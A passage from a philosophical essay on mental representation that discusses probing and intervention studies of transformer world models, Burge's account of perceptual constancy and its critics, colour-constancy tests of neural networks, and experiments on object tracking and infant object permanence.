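Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the most accurate of these networks, which had learned from random walks, and found a good map. They identified a pattern of activity for each intersection and used these patterns to locate the taxi with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network used the patterns, they changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination. The network's next move then led from that intersection to the destination at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, though one success per intersection is a lenient standard. The evidence for streets is weaker. When they inserted the pattern for an intersection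 and gave the network a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to the network's difficulty tracking the taxi's position. The network fits the patterns for thousands of intersections into a small part of its activity, so they overlap. In the rides used to reconstruct the map, the taxi typically started 32 moves from its destination, compared with nine in training. On such long rides, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and another intersection's pattern can become the strongest. About 8.5% of the rides included an illegal move.

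They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the test that compares continuations. The activity indicated the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. So failing this test doesn't show that the network represented the two routes as ending in different places.

Some of these failures are good evidence that the network represents the taxi's position, because they are the spontaneous errors the third condition requires. In about 25% of the illegal moves, the pattern for a wrong intersection was the strongest. Removing the activity specific to that intersection reduced the probability the network gave to illegal moves by 55%. It is reasonable to say that the network misrepresented where the taxi was and acted accordingly.

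Other illegal moves don't fit this description. In 24% of them, the pattern for the correct intersection was the strongest, but weaker patterns still influenced the move. In another 29%, the position signal was so degraded that the strongest competing intersection had almost nothing in common with the true one, and it is doubtful that the network represented the taxi as being anywhere in particular. The network also confuses intersections that have the same legal moves, because their patterns are similar, but its next move is then usually legal anyway. Someone who looked only at the routes would miss these errors and might misinterpret many of the others.

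The two groups disagree more about what a world model is than about the facts. Vafa and colleagues count a world model as recovered only if the network can generate all the valid sequences and no others. The network fails by that standard, whatever map it contains. Beckmann and colleagues ask what the network represents and how it uses those representations. Their answer is more relevant to whether an internal state is about an intersection, but Vafa and colleagues' result probably matters more to a passenger who needs a valid route.

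### Orbits without Newton

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for a world model in another way, by seeing how a trained network extends a few examples of a new task. The researchers took a network that predicted the paths of planets very accurately and trained it further on a small set of examples to give the force on the planet at each point. If what the network had learned was organised around Newtonian mechanics, it should have extended these examples correctly, with the force inversely proportional to the square of the distance. But when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they got a nonsensical law.

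Accurate predictions of an orbit are therefore poor evidence that a network represents force. They also don't settle whether it represents the planet's position or the shape of its path. Kepler described the planets' orbits before Newton explained them, and a network that learns only to predict positions may not need to represent forces either. As with the reconstructed street map, the test uses the network's outputs to infer what is inside it, so the network might have learned something useful about forces that the brief extra training failed to draw on.

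### The inscription error

All of this work is threatened by what Smith called an *inscription error*. As Toribio reports, Smith said that theorists commit this error when they impose their own assumptions about what exists on a computational system and then read them back off it "as if that constituted an independent empirical discovery". Toribio's example is AM, a program that was remarkably successful at mathematics. Its programmer, Douglas Lenat, later conceded that much of its success came from mathematical knowledge already implicit in Lisp, the language he had written it in.

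A probe can lead researchers to attribute their own distinctions to a network, because its output is limited to the categories they chose. Li and colleagues trained their probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, so the probes could not have produced any other classification. Interventions offer some protection against this mistake. If the researchers had invented a distinction that played no part in the network's computation, changing it should not have produced the particular moves they predicted.

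Interventions can succeed with more than one set of categories. Edits in terms of black and white worked almost as well as edits in terms of "mine" and "yours". There are other reasons to prefer "mine" and "yours". A much simpler probe can find these categories, and they explain why the linear probe for black and white failed. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's. More generally, Sutter's theorem implies that a researcher with enough freedom in choosing a translation can make interventions succeed for any algorithm.

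Findings that nobody built into the test are less likely to be inscriptions. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network groups intersections more strongly by their legal moves than by their closeness on the map. They also found activity that indicates the direction of the destination. When they removed this activity, the network still made legal moves but was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

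Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tried to identify what neurons represent without relying on an interpreter's labels. Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled the ten output neurons, and used only the connections to work out which digit each neuron stood for. This worked every time for networks trained with *dropout*, a method that randomly switches off units during training, and 38% of the time for networks with standard training. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, and both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. However, the method compared each network with a reference made from five others whose labels were already known. The connections can therefore show how a neuron relates to the other nine, but someone still has to specify which digit it stands for.

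There may be no single correct way to divide up a network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, yield more or fewer of them depending on the experimenter's settings. They think different divisions can suit different purposes. On this view, researchers can bring their own categories to a network, but it would be a mistake to report them as categories the network itself had found in the world.

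No intervention on Othello-GPT could show that it had discovered squares, because its vocabulary already had one word for each playable square. It had to learn how the squares were related, for example that C4 is next to B4, but its designers had divided the board into squares, as programmers divided the world into objects in early symbolic AI. Networks that start from the pixels of an image, which a later section discusses, are a better test for Smith's question.

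### The board or the list of moves

Othello-GPT plausibly meets all three conditions, but it is unclear what its activity is about. Suppose the secretary of an Othello club writes down E3 when the player has put her disc on F4. If the network receives the secretary's list of moves, its activity will indicate a disc on E3, which is wrong about the board on the table but right about the board the list describes.

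Harding's conditions don't determine which of these boards the network represents. She defines representation relative to a task that the researcher specifies, and leaves aside whether a model's states are about the world independently of anyone's interpretation. The network's training gives no reason to choose the board on the table either. A computer generated the 20 million games, so there were no discs for the network to be right or wrong about. If a state's content depends on what training rewarded, as several of the theories in the previous section hold, the best candidate for that content is a fact about the list, namely which moves may come next.

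Ruyant similarly argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that these models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions that their makers have constructed, rather than directly representing the world by linguistic means. Others hope that some training can connect a model to the world. Harding cites Mollo and Millière, who suggest that the methods developers use to tune current models encourage them to perform tasks that involve the world itself. A later section discusses whether this is enough for a model's words to refer to things.

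The taxi network is a harder case because its routes came from a map of real streets. If the city closed one of those streets, the network would still send taxis down it. It would then be wrong about Manhattan but still right about the map that produced its training data, and the three tests would give the same results as before. If a taxi company retrained the network every time a driver met a barrier, the streets would start to determine which of the network's states counted as errors.

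## Perceptual constancy: separating the object from its effect on the senses

A coin 1.7 cm wide seen from 1 metre and a plate 17 cm wide seen from 10 metres form images of the same size on the retina, because each takes up about 1 degree of the field of view. The light that reaches the eye from a surface, its *luminance*, is ambiguous in a similar way, because it depends on both how much light falls on the surface and what fraction the surface reflects, its *reflectance*. A luminance of 90 could come from a white surface that reflects 0.9 of a light of 100, or from a dark grey surface that reflects 0.3 of a light of 300.

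The stimulation of a sense organ is compatible with many different causes in the environment. This is called the *underdetermination problem*. Yet people usually see a plate as plate-sized, even as they walk towards it and its image on the retina grows. *Perceptual constancy* is the capacity to represent a property or thing as the same while the stimulation it causes varies. Gross's *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation* gives the example of a newspaper. Its black print reflects far more light outdoors than its white paper does indoors, but the print looks black in both places.

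### Choosing among possible causes

A visual system that has information about distance can recover an object's size by geometry:

size = 2 × distance × tan(angle / 2).

For an angle of 1 degree, this gives 1.7 cm at 1 metre and 17 cm at 10 metres. Some information about distance comes from the position of the eyes, which turn inwards to look at something near. If the eyes are 6 cm apart, the angle between their lines of sight is 3.4 degrees for an object at 1 metre, 1.7 degrees at 2 metres and 0.34 degrees at 10 metres. *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content* (Ganson, Bronner and Kerr) says that this cue, called *convergence*, stops being useful beyond about 6 metres.

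Reflectance is harder to recover, because measuring the light from a single patch can't separate reflectance from illumination. The psychologist Alan Gilchrist and his colleagues proposed that the visual system treats the highest luminance in a scene as white. If a patch with a luminance of 90 lies beside one of 270, the brighter patch counts as white, with a reflectance of about 0.9. The illumination must then be about 300, so the dimmer patch has a reflectance of about 0.3. If the same patch lies beside one of 30 instead, it is the brightest thing in view and counts as white. This rule works well in evenly lit scenes that contain something white, but it makes greys look too pale when everything in the scene is grey.

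Colour vision seems to depend on several assumptions of this kind. Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, discuss three: that the brightest area is white, that the colours of a scene average to grey, and that the contrast between an object and its immediate surroundings stays about the same when the light changes.

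Bayes's theorem states how such assumptions should combine with the evidence in an image:

P(scene | image) = P(image | scene) × P(scene) / P(image).

A white surface in dim light and a grey surface in bright light are equally likely to produce a luminance of 90, so the luminance alone doesn't show which is present. If the dim scene is four times as common, its probability is 80%. If there is also a sharp shadow nearby, and such shadows occur in 5% of the dim scenes and 60% of the bright ones, the odds change from 4 to 1 in favour of the dim scene to 3 to 1 against it, so the surface is probably grey. A visual system can produce results that match this calculation without reasoning. Springle (2019) reports in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function* that Tyler Burge thinks perceptual systems make inferences only in a metaphorical sense.

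### How constant is perception?

Psychologists often measure constancy with the *Brunswik ratio*:

ratio = (match − image) / (object − image).

For example, a woman looks at the 17 cm plate from 10 metres and adjusts a disc 1 metre away until it seems just as large. A setting of 1.7 cm matches the images and gives a ratio of 0, while 17 cm matches the objects and gives a ratio of 1. A setting of 14 cm gives (14 − 1.7) / (17 − 1.7), or about 0.8.

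Heidari-Gorji and colleagues use a measure of the same form for colour. In virtual reality, participants memorised a grey lizard under neutral light, spent a minute under another light, and then chose the matching lizard from five. Choosing the one with the same surface colour as the original counted as 100% constancy. Choosing the one that reflected the same light to the eye as the original had under neutral light counted as 0%. Two others fell between these, and choosing the fifth meant overcorrecting for the change in light.

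For size and shape, how much constancy people show depends on what the experimenter asks. Springle describes a 1977 review by V. R. Carlson that separated three kinds of instruction. People asked to match the projected image came close to doing so. Those asked how an object looked showed full constancy or fell short of it, and those asked how it really was showed full constancy or overshot. Falling short is called *underconstancy*, and researchers have found it even when there are plenty of cues to distance. The philosopher Gary Hatfield points out that with full constancy a long hallway would not seem to narrow. In a 1902 experiment, people who adjusted cords on a table until they looked parallel set them farther apart at the far end.

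### Burge's thesis

Burge uses constancy to distinguish perception from mere sensory registration. A square table produces very different retinal images when seen from different chairs, but a person continues to see one square table. Her perceptual state therefore corresponds to the table's shape and not to any pattern on her retina. Burge calls this *objectification* and, in a passage that Adams and Maher quote, describes it as "separating what occurs on an individual's sensory surfaces" from what it signifies about the environment. A state that does this is about something beyond the perceiver, and it can be right or wrong about that thing. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge considers constancies "certainly sufficient" for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

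Burge calls the built-in assumptions *formation principles*. They describe how the visual system turns stimulation into perception, but the system doesn't represent them, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws. An infant can therefore see a table as square without knowing anything about perspective, which is one reason he thinks many philosophers have over-intellectualised perception. The processing takes place in parts of the visual system, but the perception belongs to the whole animal, which uses it to navigate and to find food and mates.

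On this account, misperception arises when principles suited to normal conditions operate in abnormal ones. An Ames room has a slanted back wall but looks rectangular through a peephole. If two people of equal height stand in its back corners, one 3 metres from the viewer and the other 6 metres away, the farther person's retinal image is half as tall as the nearer person's. The viewer's visual system treats the room as rectangular and both people as equally far away, so the farther person looks half as tall as the nearer one. The visual system has not malfunctioned, and the error need not harm the viewer. Burge can therefore explain the error without the appeal to practical failure that he thinks teleosemantics needs.

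### The frog's fly and the salmon's stream

The earlier frog example left open whether the state that makes a frog snap represents anything beyond a dark patch on its retina. Early researchers thought frogs' feeding depended almost entirely on retinal cells that respond to small, dark, moving spots. Later experiments by David Ingle, which Adams and Maher describe by quoting the philosopher Peter Schulte, were evidence against this. Frogs usually didn't try to eat large, distant objects that cast small spots on the retina, but they did respond to small objects close enough to cast large spots.

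A fly 1 cm long at 30 cm and a bird 10 cm long at 3 metres cast images of the same size. If a frog snaps at the fly and ignores the bird, the size of the image can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the state controlling the snap is about something in the environment. But it doesn't show whether the state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", because the frog would also snap at a pellet of the same size at the same distance. Constancy helps to determine whether a state represents an object or the object's effect on the senses, but there may still be several things in the environment that the state could represent.

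Salmon are a more difficult case. Adults return from the ocean to the streams where they hatched, relying on smell for much of the way. In Gross's summary of Burge's explanation, a salmon moves its head from side to side, sampling the water for chemical traces, and swims towards the side where they are stronger. It keeps its heading although the water around it varies, so this is a constancy of a sort. Burge denies that it is a *perceptual* constancy, because the sampling and its connection to the fish's movements explain the behaviour, and adding a state that represents the direction of the stream would explain nothing more. He also points out that no known state of the salmon's sense of smell determines both the direction and the distance of anything.

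The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Burge has generalised too quickly from vision. Salmon learn the smell of their home stream before or during their migration to the sea, and later recognise it in a complex, constantly changing mixture of smells. This looks like a constancy of smell, even if not of direction. It also seems to allow for error. If someone poured the right chemicals into another river and a salmon swam up it, one could say the fish had mistaken that river for its own.

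Burge could reply that the fish had learned to follow certain chemicals and was still following them. Measuring the constancy more carefully wouldn't settle this disagreement because, as Gross explains, Burge counts a constancy as perceptual only if the mechanism behind it operates on representations. That makes it trivially true that perceptual constancies are sufficient for representation, and we have to know whether the salmon represents anything before we can say whether its constancy is perceptual. Burge accepts that constancies can't serve as a neutral test. He asks instead whether the best explanation of an ability needs states that can be accurate or inaccurate. The frog's adjustment to real size plausibly does need them, but the answer for the salmon depends on whether the fish does anything more than follow a stronger smell.

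### Is the distal world more real?

Burge also says that constancies, in a sense, distinguish appearance from reality. Adams and Maher object that the image on the retina is just as real as the table. To be an appearance, it would have to present the table as being some way, and Burge agrees that retinal images represent nothing. They conclude that a constancy mechanism distinguishes one real thing from another that is farther away. They compare such mechanisms with shivering, which has the function of indicating a drop in the body's core temperature and can occur without one. Burge would call shivering a mere sensory response, so they ask why a state should count as a representation just because its function is to indicate something more distant.

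They also doubt that variation in the stimulation makes the difference. A sphere casts the same outline from every direction, but it would be odd to conclude that people represent cubes and not spheres. This example is weaker than it looks, because the sphere's image still grows as the viewer approaches and its shading changes with the light, so seeing a sphere involves constancies too.

Adams and Maher are right that distance alone can't turn a response into a representation. But Burge can give up the comparison with appearance and reality and still argue from explanation. A drop in temperature, or a signal of one, explains shivering. To explain why a frog snaps at a fly whether it is near or far, even though the images differ, one has to mention the fly's size.

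This argument fails if some feature of the stimulation stays constant along with the object. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues cite Hans Wallach's 1948 finding that how light a disc looks depends on the ratio of its luminance to that of the surrounding ring. The luminance ratio between a newspaper's black print and white paper is much the same indoors and outdoors. A system could therefore show constancy by responding to this ratio at the retina, without representing the newspaper.

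Human vision probably isn't like that. Ganson and colleagues note that ratios give at best relative lightness, while people see specific shades. Human colour constancy also uses several partly redundant cues, including the immediate surroundings, the brightest patch and the average colour of the scene. These different features of the stimulation support the same response because each provides evidence about the surface. Constancy based on many cues is therefore better evidence for Burge's view than constancy based on one.

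Another problem is underconstancy. Constancy mechanisms often produce a compromise between an object's real size and the size of its image, so Adams and Maher think it is false that frogs respond to real size *rather than* image size. Springle goes further and argues that constancies probably don't function to represent the world accurately, and that perception might serve to guide action instead. Her example is a surveillance camera that can follow a suspect although nothing in its visual processing identifies what it is following.

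Burge can reply that partial constancy is partial inaccuracy. The woman who set the disc to 14 cm was 3 cm out if her perception was about the plate, but 12.3 cm out if it was about the image, so the plate is clearly the better candidate. But Burge attributes misperception to abnormal conditions, and underconstancy also occurs in good light with plenty of cues. He still needs to explain why a system whose function is to get sizes right regularly gets them slightly wrong. Perhaps a small, predictable error does little harm, though this explanation would bring practical success back into the account.

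### Perception without constancy

Ganson and colleagues argue that perception does not require constancies, even by Burge's standards. Burge treats seeing distance by convergence as a clear example of perception. But the angles of the eyes determine the distance to the point they are looking at, so the visual system needs no extra assumption to choose among possible distances. It also does not have to separate two factors that are combined in the stimulation, as lightness constancy separates reflectance from illumination.

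Burge answers that a red circle, a blue square and a rough black object can all look equally far away, although they stimulate the eye very differently. He calls this distance constancy. Ganson and colleagues think this makes constancy too easy, because the taste of juniper in gin also stays stable when someone dilutes the gin very slightly, yet Burge doesn't want to count taste as perception on that ground.

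In *Review of Tyler Burge*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the broader complaint that Burge denies content to smells, sensations of heat and many of a honey bee's visual states by stipulation. Someone who comes in from the snow and finds a lukewarm bath hot seems to be wrong about the water, and it's hard to see why this should depend on whether the sense of temperature has constancies. Schwarz adds that Burge ignores Bayesian models of perception, which attribute content to perceptual states without tying it to constancies. Burge could drop the claim that constancies are necessary, which he only conjectures, and still hold that they are sufficient.

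Ganson and colleagues reject that claim too. They use Fred Dretske's example of a rat that finds treats near the white walls of a maze and learns to follow those walls. If white walls stopped indicating treats, the rat would stop following them, so what its sensory state indicates helps to explain its behaviour. An animal with a fixed, innate response would carry on as before. They argue that giving the animal with the innate response a constancy mechanism would improve its discrimination but wouldn't make the meaning of its states explain what it does.

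Burge thinks that the relevant kinds of learning already presuppose representation. This seems right about the rat, which must be able to tell white walls from grey ones in different lights before it can learn where the treats are. Dretske's test shows whether an animal has learned what a thing it perceives indicates, so an animal could fail the test and still perceive the wall's colour. But Ganson and colleagues have identified a gap in the argument that constancy is sufficient for representation. A constancy may explain how an animal discriminates so well without showing that its states need accuracy conditions.

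### Constancy in neural networks

Neural networks can acquire colour constancy through training. In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy* (2020), Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues trained networks to identify the surface colour of an object floating in a simulated room. Their images combined 1,600 surface colours with 279 natural lights, so the light reaching the camera from the object was a poor guide to its surface colour on its own. The networks did very well, even under lights they had never encountered. Their performance fell sharply as the researchers removed cues from the room, so they had evidently learned to use the background to compensate for the light.

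These networks learned from labels that gave the correct colour. *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy* (Ernst, López and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a network to form similar internal representations of successive views of an object as the light changed. The representations became largely independent of the light. However, the training procedure assumed that successive views showed the same object, so the network did not have to learn this.

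Heidari-Gorji and colleagues gave the lizard task to a network that estimates the surface colour at every pixel. Both the network and the human participants showed high constancy in ordinary scenes. The researchers then made particular cues useless, for example by placing the lizards on a leaf whose colour did not change with the light. Constancy declined in similar ways for the network and the people when the surroundings or the scene's average colour no longer helped. This is better evidence that they use similar cues than their high constancy in ordinary scenes, which they could have achieved by different methods.

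Illusions can provide the same kind of evidence. In the Ponzo illusion, two horizontal lines of equal length cross a pair of converging lines that look like railway tracks, and the upper one looks longer. The standard explanation is that the visual system treats the upper line as farther away and so corrects its size. *MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological tests for neural networks, cites a study that found no such effect in VGG-19, an older image classifier. VGG-19 may not correct size for distance, or it may use different cues to do so.

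Many kinds of constancy can be tested in a single vision-language model, a system that answers questions about images. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 of these models. Average accuracy was 72% for shape, 59% for colour and 58% for size, but individual models' overall scores ranged from below 20% to above 90%. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 12 percentage points higher on average. Sun, Wang and colleagues ask whether the models' constancy is "functional", meaning stable under physical changes, or only "correlational", a product of what their training data happened to cover. For example, a model could call a tilted plate round because it has learned that plates are usually round, without working out the shape of the plate in the image.

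Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) made this shortcut less useful in *AppCon-Bench* by generating images of simple shapes, such as spheres and bumpy blobs, in 135 materials that varied in properties such as roughness. In one task, people and 12 models saw a reference object and chose which of two others was made of the same material. The two candidates had the same shape and lighting, and the reference differed from them in either shape or lighting. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Of the models, Qwen3.8-27B did best.

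| | Lighting differed | Shape differed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.3% | 83.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.9% | 74.1% | 77.0% |

The model was slightly better than people at compensating for lighting but clearly worse at compensating for shape, and the same pattern appeared in two harder versions of the task. Trials that were difficult for people also tended to be difficult for the model. In another task, judging whether two objects were made of the same material, several models did better than people, including Gemma-4-31B, which scored 71% compared with 63% for people. All 12 models tested were open-weight and had at most 38 billion parameters, so the results don't rule out better performance by larger systems.

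Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers alone can't show how it represents a material. The editing experiments on Othello-GPT suggest a way to find out. If a network has separated illumination from reflectance, researchers could change its internal estimate of the light from 100 to 300 without changing the image. For a patch with a luminance of 90, its estimate of the reflectance should then fall from 0.9 to 0.3. That result would be strong evidence that the network uses a representation of the surface. If the estimate didn't fall as predicted, the network might still have constancy, since people can have good colour constancy while judging the illumination poorly.

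### If Burge is right about constancy

A network that passed such a test would satisfy Burge's constancy requirement without needing language, concepts or consciousness. But Adams and Maher report that Burge also thinks perceptual states must have evolved biological functions, and Gross explains that he thinks their content depends partly on how an animal uses them to satisfy its needs. The colour networks didn't evolve and have no needs, so on a strict reading of Burge they don't perceive anything. One could replace evolved functions with functions acquired in training, as some of the theories discussed earlier allow, but this would revise his view.

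It is also unclear what a network trained on computer-generated images represents. The lizards in the virtual-reality experiment had no surfaces, only numbers in a rendering program. The participants had spent their lives looking at real surfaces, so it makes sense to say that they mistakenly saw the lizards as having surface colours. A network trained only on rendered images has had no contact with real surfaces, so its states might be about the program's numbers instead. The case that it represents surfaces would be stronger if it were trained with a camera in a real room.

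The taxi network, which learned from lists of moves, had similar activity after different routes to the same intersection, which resembles constancy. But a starting point and a complete list of turns determine where the taxi is, so the input is compatible with only one position. Ganson and colleagues note that Burge describes some comparable cases in animals as "computation without representation", and he would probably say the same here. The errors that researchers traced to the network's encoded position are a reason to disagree with him, because they suggest that a state can misrepresent something even if its input, processed correctly, would determine the right answer.

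Even perfect colour constancy wouldn't be enough for a system to register an object as an object. According to Gross, Burge thinks that an animal could perceive lightness or colour without representing any spatial relations. Similarly, the network that did the lizard task estimated a colour for every pixel, but its output didn't indicate which pixels belonged to the same lizard. The researchers had to mark out each lizard themselves and average the colours inside it.

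## How people and infants single out and follow an object

"It's raining" and "there's more water here" report that something is present at a place, without picking out any particular thing. The philosopher P. F. Strawson called such statements *feature-placing*. They don't identify anything that could be counted or encountered again later. The network that estimated a colour for every pixel also placed features. Its output was in effect "green here, green here, brown there", which could describe one lizard or three. To register a lizard as an object, a system has to find where the lizard stops and the leaf begins. If a twig hides the lizard's middle, the system has to treat the head and tail as parts of one thing. If the lizard runs under the leaf and out again, the system has to treat it as the same animal.

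*Infants' Metaphysics* (Xu and Carey, 1996) uses "individuation" for establishing the boundaries of objects and "numerical identity" for being the same object encountered at another time. Numerical identity differs from similarity, since two new tennis balls can be exactly alike, and a ball left outside all winter is still the same ball even though it looks different. Concepts that give criteria for individuation and numerical identity, such as "dog" but not "water", are called *sortals*. Adults' most general sortal is *bounded physical object*, and its criteria concern only space and time. For example, a single object can't get from one place to another without travelling between them.

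Some philosophers thought that a creature needs a great deal of logic to represent particular things. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Quine held that it must be able to represent what makes things of a kind the same or different, and that this requires plurals, pronouns and a way of expressing identity. Strawson also required general criteria for recognising a thing again. Burge objects that Strawson never considered whether someone could single out a thing simply by perceiving it. Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world*, argues against Quine and Piaget that even young infants have at least one sortal, physical object. Experiments on adults and infants bear on this dispute because they can show what people can do without describing a thing or before they can speak.

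### Object files

In 1992, Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs published experiments in which, typically, two boxes on a screen each briefly show a letter, the letters vanish and the boxes move. A single letter then appears in one box, and the participant names it as fast as she can. Suppose she takes 550 milliseconds to name a letter she hasn't just seen, 530 if it was previously in the other box, and 510 if it was previously in the same box. The first 20 milliseconds saved come from ordinary priming, since seeing a letter anywhere makes it easier to name again. The other 20 are saved only when the letter reappears in the same box.

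This extra benefit moves with the box instead of staying where the letter first appeared (summarised in Pylyshyn, 2001, *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*). The usual explanation is that the visual system keeps an *object file* for each box, a temporary record that collects information about one thing as it moves and changes.

Moving the boxes made it possible to tell whether vision files information by object or by place. In a 1985 study by Nissen, people who were given a colour seemed to find its location first and then use the location to retrieve the shape. This suggested filing by place, but nothing in that study moved, so filing by object would have produced the same results.

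Vision may keep track of both objects and locations. People are slow to return their attention to something they attended to up to a second earlier. Tipper and colleagues found that this slowness follows a moving object, but their later work suggested that it can also stay at the old location. The letter experiments show only that information about the letter became linked to the box, not that participants take the box to be a lasting thing.

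### Following several things at once

In 1988, Pylyshyn and Storm developed a harder test called *multiple-object tracking*. A participant sees, say, ten identical dots, and five of them flash to mark them as targets. All ten then move unpredictably for about ten seconds. One dot flashes, and the participant says whether it was a target. People can track up to four or five targets, and participants in the original study were right more than 85% of the time.

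That score doesn't mean people follow all five targets perfectly. Someone who loses one target and takes it for a non-target will still be right about nine of the ten dots, or 90%. Someone who loses two will still be right about 80%. Even so, the result is hard to explain without some way of following several dots at once. The dots look alike, so only their positions distinguish them, and those positions keep changing. Pylyshyn and Storm simulated a single beam of attention that visited the targets in turn, stored each one's position, and later returned to whichever dot was nearest the stored position. The simulation often switched to the wrong dot and did much worse than people.

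A single wide beam of attention covering all the targets doesn't explain the result either. People were no better at noticing changes to non-target dots inside the area enclosed by the targets than outside it. Pylyshyn concedes that he can't rule out some alternatives, such as four separate beams or a process that records all the target positions in parallel.

How well people track a dot also depends on how it disappears. Scholl and Pylyshyn made dots vanish gradually along an edge, as if they were passing behind a screen, and people continued to track them even when the screen was invisible. When the dots disappeared and reappeared at the same times and places, but by shrinking to a point and growing back, people tracked them much less well. In other experiments, people failed to notice when a dot they were tracking changed colour or shape while it was out of sight.

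### Holding on to a thing without describing it

Pylyshyn proposes that vision has four or five *visual indexes*, which work like pointers in a computer program. Something that suddenly appears can attract an index, which then stays attached as the thing moves and changes. The index gives the rest of the mind access to the thing but contains no description of it.

Pylyshyn argues that descriptions alone would not be enough. Suppose a woman is watching two seemingly identical ants and notices that one has a bent leg. To add this to what she already knows about that ant, she has to find the right record. If her records describe both ants as small, black and six-legged, she can't use the descriptions to choose between them, and the ants have moved since she stored their positions. She needs a way to pick out the ant without describing it, as the word "that" does. He also thinks that concepts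 must connect to the world in this way at some point, because defining each concept by means of others would never connect any of them to the world.

An experiment by Burkell and Pylyshyn supports the idea of direct access. Eleven black crosses appeared on a screen, and three to five more were added a second later. All the crosses then turned into red or green slanted lines, and the participant searched the later items for a particular line, such as a green one leaning left. The difficulty of the search depended only on the later items, as if the other lines were absent. Spreading the later items farther apart did not slow the search, which suggests that people went straight to them without scanning the space between.

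Pylyshyn's own test suggests that attaching an index to something doesn't amount to taking it as an object. To find out whether someone represents a thing under a description, he asks whether she could misperceive it. An index can't misrepresent its object because it doesn't represent it as anything, so in the terms used here it has a target but no content.

People make mistakes when they track dots. For example, when a target passes close to another dot, the index may move to the wrong one. The participant's later judgment that this dot is one of those that flashed is then wrong, but the index is not, because it attributes nothing to the dot. Burge distinguishes two elements in a perceptual state, one that singles out a thing and one that attributes something to it, and an index could supply at most the first.

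It is also unclear whether indexes attach to objects. Pylyshyn says that they attach to clusters of visual features, or *proto-objects*, which usually correspond to physical things. A simple rule could keep an index in place by treating a cluster as the same one if most of its elements are still there a moment later. A program with this rule could follow a shadow as easily as it follows a beetle. People can even track two patterns that occupy the same place on a screen, as long as each pattern's features change gradually.

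This rule isn't enough to track something behind an invisible screen, because for a moment there is no cluster to follow. The visual system treats gradual disappearance along an edge as a sign that the thing is still there, an assumption that is much safer for solid objects than for many other things. But the system may work according to this assumption without representing it, as Burge thinks it does with the principles that govern constancy. Indexes therefore seem to let people follow one thing among several, but they don't seem to be enough for people to take that thing to be a bounded, solid body.

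### The rod behind the block

Infants can't report what they see, so psychologists measure how long they look. An infant who sees the same display repeatedly usually looks at it less and less, which psychologists call *habituation*. If she then looks longer at a new display, she has probably noticed a difference.

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, used this method to test whether infants see a partly hidden object as one thing. They showed infants averaging just under four months old a black rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once an infant's looking time had fallen by half, they removed the block and alternated between trials showing her a complete rod and trials showing her two pieces of rod with a 10 cm gap between them. If she had seen a single rod behind the block, the two pieces should be more novel to her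 than the complete rod.

The 16 infants in this group looked much longer at the pieces than they had at the end of habituation, but did not look longer at the complete rod. To test whether infants simply prefer broken rods, Kellman and Spelke first showed another 16 infants a different display, in which the top of the rod moved and the bottom stayed still. These infants later looked equally at the complete rod and the pieces.

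For half of the infants who saw the two ends move together, the block hid a gap. If these infants took the rod to be whole, they were wrong, although they saw the same thing as the others. The experiment can't show that they would have recognised their mistake.

Infants of this age did not see a connected object when the rod was stationary, even if its visible parts had the same colour and lined up, which are cues that adults use all the time. This result is evidence against the Gestalt psychologists' view that object perception begins with a tendency to see the simplest and most regular arrangement. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues report in *Gestalt relations and object perception* that infants also don't seem to use similar colours or aligned edges to find the boundary between adjacent objects. Later experiments by Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) suggest that infants rely on how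 surfaces move in three-dimensional space, so the constancy of perceived motion may help them see objects as wholes.

Kellman and Spelke suggested that infants innately conceive of an object as something connected that moves independently of other things. But in 1996, Slater and colleagues found that newborns treat the moving rod as separate pieces. Infants may have to learn that things that move together are connected, or newborns may not yet see the motion well enough to use it, so the finding doesn't settle whether this conception is innate.

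### The rotating screen

Piaget thought that for young infants, an object stops existing when it goes out of sight. He observed that infants younger than about nine months don't lift a cloth to get a toy they have just seen someone cover. But getting the toy requires two actions, lifting the cloth and taking the toy, and an infant might know where the toy is without being able to combine them. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, therefore designed a test that required no reaching.

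Twenty-one infants, on average five months and 12 days old, watched a screen rotate back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. After the infants had habituated to this, the experimenters put a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it after 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen rotated through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone, but the box was there again when the screen returned. A one-way mirror and a second screen made the impossible event look seamless.

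The infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials, although they had already seen its full rotation many times. A difference this large would occur by chance about four times in 10,000. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that the infants knew the box was still there and that one solid object can't pass through another.

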